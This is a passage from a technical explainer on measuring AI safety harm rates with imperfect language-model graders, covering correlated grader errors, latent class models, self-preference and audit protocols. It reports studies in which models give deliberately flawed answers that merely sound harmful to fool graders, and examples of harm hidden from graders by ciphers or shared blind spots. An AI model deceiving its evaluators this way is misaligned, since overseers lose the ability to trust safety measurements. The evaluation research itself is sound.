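In the first three-grader example, the graders were 90%, 85% and 80% accurate and their errors were independent, so graders 2 and 3 were both wrong on 3% of responses. Suppose they are instead both wrong on 7.5%, perhaps because both flag refusals that mention weapons. Each grader is wrong as often as before, but graders 2 and 3 now agree on 80% of responses instead of 71%, which raises c₂₃ from 0.42 to 0.60. The formula then gives a₁ = √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.60) = 0.67, and similarly a₂ = 0.84 and a₃ = 0.72.

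| Grader | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 83% |
| 2 | 85% | 92% |
| 3 | 80% | 86% |

Grader 1, the best grader, now ranks last. The formula counts the extra agreement between graders 2 and 3 as evidence that both are accurate, and grader 1 looks inaccurate because it disagrees with them fairly often.

Shared mistakes also make verdicts on individual responses less reliable. When graders 2 and 3 agree with each other but not with grader 1, they are right only 52% of the time, assuming grader 1's errors are still independent of theirs. Someone who relied on the estimated accuracies would calculate that they are right 93% of the time.

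A fourth grader with independent errors would reveal that some graders share errors, but not which ones. In the test from the previous section, c₁₄ × c₂₃ would be larger than the other two products, which could mean that graders 2 and 3 share errors or that graders 1 and 4 do. Suppose the fourth grader's actual accuracy is 75%. If graders 2 and 3 share errors, as they do in this example, the four accuracies are 90%, 85%, 80% and 75%. If graders 1 and 4 share errors instead, the accuracies are 83%, 92%, 86% and 71%. When half of the responses are harmful, both explanations predict exactly the same share of responses for every pattern of verdicts.

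### An error that all the graders share

Suppose that all three graders are wrong on the same 5% of responses and err independently on the rest, with the same overall accuracies as before. The three pairs then agree on 86%, 82% and 78% of responses, and the formula gives accuracies of 95%, 90% and 85%, each five points too high. The ranking is correct and no estimate is impossible, so the results show no sign of a problem.

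When harm is rare, a shared blind spot can hide much of it. Suppose 4% of responses are harmful and readable by graders A, B and C from the previous section. Another 2% are harmful but written in a cipher that none of the graders can decode, so they grade them just as they grade safe ones. The true harm rate is 6%, but the verdicts are the same as if it were 4%.

| Grader | Estimated sensitivity | True sensitivity |
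|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 55% |
| B | 90% | 63% |
| C | 60% | 41% |

Adding more graders with the same blind spot would not help detect it, because their verdicts would pass every test of independence. A later section proves that, in general, no method can detect an error common to all graders from their verdicts alone.

Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, builds on a 1988 result by Uebersax to explain why the estimates tend to be too favourable. A latent class model, such as Dawid and Skene's, sorts items into two hidden groups, one that graders flag often and one they flag rarely. It reports how often a grader flags items in the second group as that grader's false positive rate. But the groups may not match the truth exactly, in which case some safe items are in the group that graders flag often. The grader's real false positive rate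 is an average over the safe items in both groups, so it cannot be lower than the reported rate. The same argument applies to misses.

The argument requires the true label to affect the verdicts only through the hidden group. That condition fails when just two of three graders share errors, which is how grader 1's estimate could be too low in the first example.

Medical data show how large the effect can be. Spencer cites results from 666 people who took three hearing tests and whose true diagnoses were known.

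| Hearing test | False positive rate, true | False positive rate, estimated | False negative rate, true | False negative rate, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 13% | 34% | 16% |
| 2 | 36% | 13% | 38% | 24% |
| 3 | 54% | 31% | 25% | 10% |

The model also estimated that 54% of people had impaired hearing, when the true share was 42%. The data come from Pepe and Janes, who derive the three-test formulas in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) and warn that the formulas have no basis when conditional independence fails.

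In another study that Spencer cites, 954 graduates answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a failing or near-failing grade. According to university records, the first question missed 26% of those who had, but the latent class model estimated that it missed 2%. Someone who forgets or hides a bad grade probably does so on all three questions, and the model counts these consistent answers as true.

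Correcting for graders' errors can be better than not correcting at all, even if the correction wrongly assumes that the errors are independent. In simulations of medical tests, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates, but that treating one imperfect test as the truth was much worse.

### Nine graders, about two votes

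Measuring how much language models share errors requires items with trustworthy labels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item. The main task was language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli sampled 1,000 items, with equal numbers from those with high, moderate and low agreement among people, and treated the most common human label as correct.

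The nine graders came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each was wrong on 28% to 36% of items. For each grader, Kohli wrote down a 1 for every item it got wrong and a 0 for every item it got right. The error correlation φ between two graders is the ordinary correlation between their lists. φ averaged 0.39 over the 36 pairs and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

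A formula from survey sampling converts this average into an effective number of graders:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the actual number. It comes from the variance of an average. Averaging k independent measurements divides the variance by k, but if each pair has correlation φ, it only divides the variance by n_eff. For the nine graders, n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, with a 95% interval from 2.07 to 2.31. Five graders would already give 1.96. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ, so even an unlimited number of graders like these would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones.

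All nine graders were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. The graders all gave the same verdict on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of these, whereas independent graders of the same quality would have been right on about 99.98% of their unanimous verdicts.

The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single grader at 71.8%. Kohli simulated graders that kept their own error rates but erred independently, and their majority was right 94% of the time. Allowing for some items being harder than others, as measured by how much people disagreed about them, explained only 7% of the gap, or 14% when difficulty was divided more finely into ten levels. Language models may find different items hard than people do, in which case shared difficulty explains more of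 the gap than this measure shows.

Some of the "errors" are also debatable, since no label had a majority among annotators on 22 of the 51 items that all the graders got wrong. But ambiguity cannot be the main explanation, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

Choosing graders from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. Pairs from the same family had an average φ of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined graders from different families, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best grader from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93, because the best graders tended to fail on the same hard items. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature hardly changed the result,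 and asking the graders to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94.

Better ways of combining the verdicts did not help much either.

| Method | Language inference (MNLI) | Language inference (SNLI) | Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | Preference between responses (RewardBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
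| Weighting by known accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single grader | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent graders | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The Dawid–Skene method and accuracy weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the result predicted for independent graders. A method that also used the measured correlations closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than the majority vote on another. The best single grader beat every method in the table on three of the four datasets, but identifying that grader requires labels.

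Kohli measured how accurate the combined verdicts were, not how accurately one could estimate each grader's error rate. But the average correlation implies that those estimates would be too low. Suppose three graders each have an error rate of 20% on a two-way judgement, and every pair has a φ of 0.39. The three-grader formula would estimate their error rates at 11%. With the same correlation and a true error rate of 10%, it would estimate 6%.

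None of these tasks was about safety, and safety graders may share more errors or fewer. To find out, an evaluator has to measure φ, which requires labels. Kohli's estimate stabilised with 200 to 300 labelled items, but the graders were wrong on about a third of those items. A safety grader that is wrong on 5% of responses would make about ten errors in a sample of 200, which is too few to estimate a correlation well.

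More recent graders also share errors, even when they work differently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares language models that write out an explanation with Jev, a classifier-like model that returns only probabilities. On the wrong verdicts in which Jev was most confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. The test covered essays, chatbot replies and exam answers, but again not safety. Part of the overlap may come from the human labels, since raters may have followed conventions that the written rubric did not mention.

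### Modelling repeated verdicts from one grader

Statisticians have tried to save the agreement approach by modeling the shared errors. In the simplest case, one grader judges each response several times. Zhang and Martinez, whose repeated-call experiment appeared in the previous section, use a beta-binomial latent class model for this case.

The basic model assumes that a grader flags every harmful response with the same probability, while the beta-binomial model gives each response its own probability. These probabilities follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1) whose mean is the grader's sensitivity for harmful responses and its false positive rate for safe ones. A single number ρ sets how widely the probabilities spread, and it equals the correlation between two verdicts on the same response. At ρ = 0, every harmful response has the same chance of being flagged, as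 in the basic model. Near ρ = 1, the grader almost always gives the same verdict when it grades a response again.

The effective number of calls follows the same formula as the effective number of graders, with ρ in place of φ. On the easier half of VerifyBench, the benchmark of reasoning questions used in that experiment, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. For the grader with the lowest ρ, going from ten calls to twenty would raise the effective number from 1.81 to 1.89, and no number of calls would raise it above 2.

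Zhang and Martinez prove when the verdicts determine the error rates and the harm rate under this model:

- The grader must be better than chance, so that J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) is above zero.
- ρ must be below 1.
- Each response needs at least five calls, or three if ρ is already known.

With four calls, two different sets of values can produce exactly the same verdicts. Zhang and Martinez give an example, restated here in terms of harm.

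| | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 50% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 38% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 5% |
| Correlation between calls (ρ) | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Both solutions predict the same share of responses with zero, one, two, three and four flags. With a fifth call, the predicted shares differ by at most about 0.01 percentage points, so it would take roughly ten million responses to tell the two solutions apart.

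Even when all the model's assumptions hold, its estimates can be far too low. Zhang and Martinez simulated 250 items with ten calls each and error rates that added up to 25%. The model's average estimate of this sum was 23% when ρ was 0.5, 15% when ρ was 0.75 and 6% when ρ was 0.9. Many of the real graders had a ρ in the upper part of this range.

On the harder half of VerifyBench, the model's 95% intervals contained the true rate of wrongly accepted answers in 12 of 21 settings, and the true rate of wrongly rejected answers in 14. In all seven settings where the grader was no better than chance, the intervals missed both rates. A grader that is worse than chance makes the model mislabel the two groups. In a simulation with J = −0.3 and a true rate of 30%, the average estimate was 60%.

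Even this model cannot detect errors that the grader makes every time. At ρ = 1, one can learn only the flagged rate. At lower values, the model extrapolates from the number of responses that get mixed verdicts to the number that the grader consistently misjudges, because the shape of the beta distribution links the two. This may work if consistent errors are extreme cases of ordinary uncertainty, but it will fail if they have another cause, such as a cipher the grader can't read, because those responses may produce no mixed verdicts.

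### Comparing graders with outside scores

A second approach uses anchors, which are scores from outside the group of graders, such as human ratings. Researchers usually assume that anchors do not share the graders' errors. Sunkavalli (2026) tries to test this assumption in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*.

The model describes a grader's score as true quality, plus an error that all graders share equally, plus an error of its own. An anchor's score also contains true quality and its own error, but may contain a different amount of the shared error. With two graders and two anchors, one can calculate how strongly the scores vary together:

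- K, the covariance between two graders, is the variance of true quality plus the variance of the shared error.
- M₁ and M₂ are the covariances between the graders and each anchor.
- P is the covariance between the two anchors.

The variance of true quality is then

(K × P − M₁ × M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂).

Suppose K = 1.8, M₁ = 1.2, M₂ = 1.4 and P = 1.1. The formula gives 0.30/0.30 = 1 for the variance of true quality, so the shared error accounts for the remaining 0.8 of K. If we assumed that the first anchor was free of the shared error, we would use M₁ as the variance of true quality and estimate the shared error at only 0.6. The formula is undefined when an anchor contains as much of the shared error as the graders do, because the denominator is then zero.

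Sunkavalli designed a test of the demanding assumption that all graders carry equal amounts of quality and shared error. If it holds, every pair of graders should have the same covariance. Two real groups of graders failed the test. In the first, three people rated 431 short stories, and their covariances varied by 59% of the average, when chance would rarely produce more than 25%. In the second, six language models from six providers scored answers to 499 mathematics and science questions, and their covariances varied by 17.5%, when chance would rarely produce more than 6.4%.

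For the language models, Sunkavalli also created three artificial anchors whose error correlations with the graders were meant to be 0, 0.4 and 0.7. Applying the formula despite the failed test gave estimates of 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, the last of which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. Adjusting each grader with the known correct answers improved the estimates to 0.02, 0.27 and 0.56, but nobody would have those answers in practice. Sunkavalli states that no real panel has yet qualified for the estimator.

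Passing the test would not rule out every shared error. If graders and anchors all had the same bias to the same degree, the formula would count that bias as true quality. And if the graders all used the same prompt, and the prompt added an error of its own, the tests would probably miss that too.

A more basic obstacle for safety evaluations is that the formula also needs finely graded scores. Sunkavalli shows that if graders and anchors all use ordered categories, such as ratings from 1 to 5, the verdicts cannot determine the anchor's error correlation, however many anchors are used. The same data can be consistent with a correlation of 0.3 and with one of 0.8. Verdicts of "harmful" or "safe" are the coarsest kind of rating. The estimator can handle categorical verdicts from graders only if at least three anchors have finely graded scores.

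### Different models, same verdicts

Medical statisticians faced this problem before language models existed. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, studied models that allow diagnostic tests to share errors. They showed that assuming the wrong kind of dependence biases the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which one is wrong.

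*Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021) describes two common ways to model shared errors. A random-effects model assumes that each case has its own difficulty, which affects all the tests. Applied to graders, this means that every grader is less likely to flag a harmful response when the harm is subtle. A finite mixture model assumes that some cases are so clear that every test gets them right, and that the tests err independently on the rest.

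An invented example shows how these models can disagree. Three equally good graders judge 10,000 responses and never flag a safe one. Exactly one grader flags 100 of the responses, two flag another 100, and all three flag another 100. If their errors were independent, the equal counts for one and two flags would mean that each grader has a sensitivity of 50%, and only about 33 responses would have three flags. The actual count is 100, so the errors are clearly dependent.

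In the random-effects version, the chance that a grader flags a harmful response is spread evenly between 0 and 100%. In the mixture version, 67 harmful responses are obvious to every grader, and each grader has a 50% chance of flagging each of the other 267.

| | Random effects | Finite mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no flags | 100 | 33 |
| Harmful, one flag | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful, two flags | 100 | 100 |
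| Harmful, three flags | 100 | 100 |
| Total harmful | 400 | 333 |
| Sensitivity of each grader | 50% | 60% |

Both models fit the verdicts perfectly. They differ in how many harmful responses they place among those that nobody flagged, which the verdicts don't directly show. With four graders, the two models could be distinguished, because the first predicts equal numbers of responses with one, two and three flags, while the second predicts 50% more with two flags than with one or three. In real applications, the tests differ in quality and the models are more flexible. Koukounari and colleagues report that it is typically very difficult to distinguish the two kinds of model with ten or fewer tests.

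*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* instead recommends choosing a statistical model in advance, where possible, based on what is known about the tests. For example, two blood tests that measure the same substance are likely to share errors. Kohli's results suggest that it would be a mistake to apply this reasoning to language models by assuming that graders share errors only if they come from the same family. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the graders came from different families.

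### When a few labels can decide

Labels can settle the choice between the models if they cover the responses for which the models' predictions differ. In the example, all 300 flagged responses are harmful under both models, so labelling those would not help. Among the 9,700 unflagged responses, one model predicts 100 harmful ones and the other predicts 33. If people labelled 1,000 of these at random, they would expect to find about ten harmful responses under the first model and about three under the second. That difference would usually be enough to choose between the models, but a sample of 100 would probably contain at most one harmful response under either model.

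Albert and Dodd (2008), in *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters*, extended both kinds of model to include true diagnoses for some patients. They found that this made it easier to choose between the models, and they also considered designs in which the chance of checking a patient depends on the test results. The National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* summarises their finding more strongly, stating that with true diagnoses for even a small percentage of cases, the estimated error rates hardly depended on the kind of dependence assumed.

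Even a small percentage can mean many labels when harm is rare. Koukounari and colleagues studied tests for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, using extensive simulations and two real datasets with five tests each. The models fitted poorly where few people had the disease, and they concluded that true diagnoses for some of the people were necessary in those settings. Harm is similarly rare in most safety evaluations.

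Labels may also remove the need for a model of the shared errors. Prediction-powered inference, described in the section on labelled samples, doesn't use one. Zhang and Martinez compared it with modelling the shared errors in simulations with 500 items, ten calls per item, labels for 50 randomly chosen items and a true rate of 30%.

| Method | Typical error, good grader (J = 0.75) | Typical error, weak grader (J = 0.20) |
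|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial model without labels | 8.3 points | 31.8 points |
| 50 labels alone | 6.8 points | 6.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.8 points | 8.9 points |
| Beta-binomial model with labels | 3.7 points | 6.4 points |

Combining the beta-binomial model with the labels gave the best estimate when the grader was good, and did about as well as the labels alone when the grader was weak. However, the simulated data came from that same model, so its assumptions were exactly true, while prediction-powered inference does not depend on those assumptions.

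## What if the grader makes the same mistakes as the model it grades?

A calibration sample labelled by people measures each grader's mistakes directly, so it works even when graders make the same mistakes. But if the labelled responses came from other models, the sample does not reveal blind spots that the grader shares with the target model. The grader then misses a larger share of the harmful responses from the target than it missed in the sample, and correcting the flagged rate with the measured error rates makes the target look safer than it is. Studies of exam questions show that language models share many mistakes and that graders overrate models similar to themselves, but there is much less evidence about safety verdicts. The most dependable remedy is to have people label a random sample of the target's own responses.

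### One grader, two sensitivities

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% on responses from several calibration models. A new target model has the same blind spots as the grader, so the grader's sensitivity on its responses drops to 50%, while its specificity stays at 95%. If 10% of the target's responses are harmful, the grader flags 0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 5% = 9.5% of them. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the error rates from the calibration models, gives an estimate of (0.095 + 0.95 − 1)/0.75 = 6%.

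The error can also reverse a comparison between models.

| | Target with ordinary errors | Target with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 7% | 10% |
| Grader's sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Flagged rate | 10.25% | 9.5% |
| Corrected harm rate | 7% | 6% |

Labelling more responses from the calibration models would not help. It would only narrow the confidence interval around 6%.

Safety training could produce such a target unintentionally. Suppose an older model gives 250 harmful responses in 1,000, and the grader detects 200 of them. The developer trains a new version that avoids 150 of those 200 but none of the 50 the grader misses. The new version gives 100 harmful responses, and the grader detects 50. Its sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 50%, although the grader has not changed. If the developer still corrects for 80% sensitivity, the estimated harm rate falls from 25%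 to about 6%, while the true rate falls only to 10%. One would expect this pattern if the developer used the same grader, or a similar model, to decide which responses to train away.

In the extreme case, the new version avoids every harmful response the grader can recognise. The grader then catches none of the 5% of responses that are still harmful, and the corrected harm rate is slightly below zero.

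### How often models give the same wrong answer

The largest study of shared mistakes is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a HuggingFace leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong options at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

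When two models both got a question wrong, more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average did so about 13 percentage points more often, while coming from the same company added only 2 points. On HuggingFace, sharing a company added about 7 points and sharing an architecture about 8, compared with 5 for higher accuracy. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

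They then tested what happens when a model's own answers serve as the answer key for other models. Here is an invented case with four-option questions, where the grader answers 80% correctly and the target 60%:

| | Target right | Target wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grader right | 55% | 25% |
| Grader wrong | 5% | 15% |

The key gives the target credit for the 55% where both are right and for any of the 15% where both chose the same wrong answer. If their wrong answers match on a third of that 15%, as chance would predict, the target scores 55% + 5% = 60%, which happens to equal its true accuracy. If they match on 60% of it, the target scores 64%. A target that is more accurate than the grader scores too low, because the key marks it wrong wherever it is right and the grader is wrong.

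Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture, and underrated more accurate ones. Although a safety grader doesn't usually answer the request itself, it needs much of the same knowledge to decide whether instructions for an attack would work, and it can be wrong about the same step as the model it grades.

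Studies from 2026 also find many shared errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, graders' errors stayed correlated even when the graders were each vendor's higher-tier models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, 15 small models estimated unknown quantities, and the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. At that level, 30 estimates are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. That figure probably overstates how much the models share blind spots, because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

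### Measuring similarity with CAPA

Two models can have the same accuracy and fail on entirely different questions. To measure how far their mistakes overlap, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a score called CAPA, which stands for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

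The observed agreement c_obs is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. For each question, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option, adds up the products, and then averages over questions:

c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(option) × p₂(option).

The expected agreement c_exp is what two models with unrelated errors would reach. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option, and every question has k options, then

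c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1).

The last term assumes that each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. When the number of options, k, varies between questions, the term uses the average of 1/(k − 1) over the questions.

Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, with full confidence in every answer, have an expected agreement of 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. If both are right on 70% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 6%, their observed agreement is 0.76, and their CAPA score, κₚ, is (0.76 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.31. A score of 0 would mean that they agree no more than their accuracies explain. Calculating those accuracies requires the correct answers, so CAPA cannot be computed from verdicts alone.

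Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, once with answer options and once without. They calculated CAPA scores from the multiple-choice answers. Nine graders then judged the written answers right or wrong without seeing the answer key. The grader Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

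Across all the models, the correlation between a grader's scores and the models' similarity to it averaged 0.84. Accuracy could explain much of that, because a good model and a good grader are both often right and so resemble each other. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which compare scores and similarity after removing what accuracy predicts about each. These ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were statistically significant for all nine graders. The effect was generally weaker for the largest graders.

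These results are good evidence that graders favour models that make similar mistakes to their own, but a partial correlation does not measure by how many points a grader overrates a similar model. Multiple-choice accuracy may also be an imperfect measure of the quality of the written answers, which would leave some real differences in quality uncontrolled. The study also did not vary a model's similarity to the grader while holding its ability fixed, which Goel and colleagues say would be necessary to establish cause.

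In a comparison of 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models. If that trend holds, a more accurate grader may make fewer errors than the one it replaces but share a larger fraction of them with the model it grades.

### Shared mistakes and self-preference

A grader may also favour its own responses because their style is familiar, which researchers call self-preference. Using a different model as the grader removes self-preference in this narrow sense, but the new grader may still miss the same problems as the target.

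*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) takes questions that the grader itself answered badly and compares how often the grader prefers its own bad answer with how often it prefers an equally bad answer from another model of similar ability. Only the excess counts as self-preference, because the rest reflects how hard it is to recognise a good answer to a question that the grader could not answer well.

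A similar problem arises when graders favour other models from their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had graders from four families compare pairs of responses to 194 prompts, with no model grading its own text. The obvious test is whether a Qwen grader prefers Qwen responses to other responses. By that test Qwen favoured its own family by 16 percentage points and Yi did not favour its own at all. But the Qwen responses were better on average and the Yi responses worse. Awuni and colleagues instead held the responses fixed and compared the graders:

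| Responses from | Support from graders of the same family | Support from other graders |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Two of the families had the same advantage of 7.6 points, while Llama had 3.4 points and Gemma had 8.4. Graders also found responses from their own family easier to predict word by word, and accounting for this reduced the effect in the statistical model by 61%. Familiarity therefore seems to be part of the explanation, though the analysis cannot show that it is the cause. The models date from 2024.

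Studies of newer models conflict on whether graders favor their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, including their own. Every model ranked its own answer higher than outside graders did, by between 0.32 and 2.94 places. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten recent graders, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Some scored their own responses higher than others' and some scored them lower, but the apparent self-preference disappeared once the study controlled for other differences. Whether current models prefer their own text may depend on the task and on how a study measures quality.

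The reason a grader passes harmful responses does not matter when correcting a harm rate, because the same flags are missing whether the grader favors the responses' style or fails to understand them.

### Answers that only sound harmful

Most of this evidence comes from exam questions and comparisons of quality, not from safety verdicts. The few direct comparisons on safety show that a grader's reliability varies with the target model. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that unfold over several turns, people checked two graders on responses from five target models. The GPT grader agreed with people especially rarely on responses from DeepSeek and Qwen3. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also differed between targets, although the samples were small. Neither study tested whether shared blind spots caused these differences.

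Targets can also cause errors in the other direction. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found that some models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but contain deliberate flaws. These answers fooled all the tested graders that read only the response. The behaviour varied unpredictably even within a model family, and more capable models were better at it.

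The effect on a corrected harm rate can be large. Suppose 2% of a target's responses give working harmful instructions, 10% only sound harmful, and 88% are plainly safe. The grader from the first example flags 80% of the working instructions and 5% of the plainly safe responses. Suppose it also flags 60% of the responses that only sound harmful. Its flagged rate is then 1.6% + 4.4% + 6.0% = 12%. Correcting this with the error rates from the first example gives a harm rate of 9.3%, more than four times the true rate.

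That count treats fake instructions as safe, unlike the compliance rubric described earlier. It suits an evaluation of how much a model could help an attacker. Such an evaluation needs a grader that can tell whether the instructions would work.

Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They took 154 responses from the strategic dishonesty data in which a model gave a deliberately inaccurate answer. They also reordered the steps in 137 ordinary how-to guides, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes so that the procedure would fail. Every grading method ran on Gemini 3 Flash.

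| Method | Flawed answers flagged | Verdicts changed by harmless reordering | Verdicts changed by harmful reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 57.8% | 26.6% | 71.9% |
| Plain prompt with web search | 57.1% | 13.3% | 81.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| JADES, which grades a response in parts | 79.2% | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% | 7.8% | 16.9% |
| SEAV, their own method | 42.2% | 9.6% | 61.0% |

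SEAV splits a response into steps, checks each one with a web search, works out which steps depend on earlier ones, and scores whether someone could follow the procedure. It made the fewest wrong flags but still flagged 42% of the flawed answers. On the reordered guides, the plain prompt with web search distinguished harmful from harmless changes at least as well as SEAV did. However, it accepted only 60 of the 137 guides in their original order, while SEAV accepted 136.

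Some of the flags may be correct. Wu and colleagues did not check each of the 154 responses, and a model that tries to sabotage its answer may fail. Still, a grader with a low false positive rate on ordinary refusals could have a very high one on a model that tries to sabotage its answers.

Panfilov and colleagues found one reliable way to detect the fakes, which was to train linear probes (simple classifiers) on the target's internal activations. This requires access to the target's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

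### When error rates can be carried over

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive exactly how wrong a correction becomes when the error rates come from other models. They study whether agents complete tasks, but the formula applies equally to harm. With unlimited data, the corrected rate differs from the true one by

[θ(Se_target − Se_cal) + (1 − θ)(Sp_cal − Sp_target)] / J_cal,

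where "cal" marks the values from the calibration sample and J_cal is Se_cal + Sp_cal − 1. In the first example this is 0.10 × (−0.30)/0.75, or −4 points, which takes 10% to 6%. A much smaller change in specificity would do almost as much damage. If specificity fell from 95% to 92% and sensitivity stayed the same, the estimate would be 3.6 points too high. The correction is right only if both error rates carry over or their changes happen to cancel.

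The formula also implies that the grader will rank two models in the wrong order if their errors differ by more than their true harm rates do. This happens in the earlier table, where the errors differ by 4 points and the true harm rates by 3.

Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three graders on web agents that suggests how far error rates can shift with the length of a run. The graders recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the agents' runs, but 18% to 48% in the longest third. An agent that tends to work in long runs would therefore score much lower than one that does equally well in short runs.

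If length explains the difference, an evaluator can measure sensitivity and specificity separately for short and long runs and apply each to the matching runs of a new agent. This works only if the grader's errors depend on nothing but the recorded features and the true label. That assumption is especially doubtful when the grader and the target share blind spots. An evaluator can record length or topic, but can record a shared false belief only after someone has discovered it. The method also needs many labels. In a simulation with 48 combinations of features, 600 labels covered the combinations that made up only 21% of the new agents' runs, and even 4,800 labels covered only 80%.

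The protocol that Ameur and colleagues propose therefore relies on labels from the target itself when there is a budget for them:

1. Fix the set of tasks and keep the target model unchanged.
2. Have people label a random pilot sample, in which every response has a known chance of selection.
3. Check whether the older labels cover the kinds of responses that the target gives, and whether the grader is informative about them.
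4. Label a second random sample, choosing more of the responses whose labels are hard to predict.
5. Estimate the rate from the audit. Without an audit or adequate coverage, report a range.
6. Report a range of possible ranks for each model when the data do not settle the order.

The estimate starts with a predicted probability of harm for every response. For each labelled response, one subtracts the prediction from the label (1 if harmful, 0 if not), divides by the chance that the response was selected for labelling, and adds the result to the sum of the predictions. The estimate is this total divided by the number of responses. Suppose a response had a prediction of 10% and a 12% chance of selection, and was labelled harmful. Its correction adds 0.9/0.12, or 7.5, to the total, which makes up for similar responses that nobody labelled. Bad predictions make the estimate less precise but do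 not bias it, even if they are bad because the grader makes the same mistakes as the target.

In a simulated comparison of four agents, the ordinary correction was off by up to 24.5 points. Its 95% intervals contained the true rate 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. The audited estimates were off by less than 0.3 points on average, and their intervals contained the true rate about 94% to 95% of the time. The protocol also includes wider intervals that remain valid when evaluators check the results after every response and stop when they like. In 200 simulated runs, these intervals contained the true rate at every check 99.5% of the time, compared with 54% for ordinary intervals.

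Ameur and colleagues have not yet tried the protocol on live graders. Their simulations show that it works when its assumptions are true, but do not show how much real error rates differ between targets. The team has registered an experiment on the effect of run length but has not carried it out.

### Labels, evidence or a different grader

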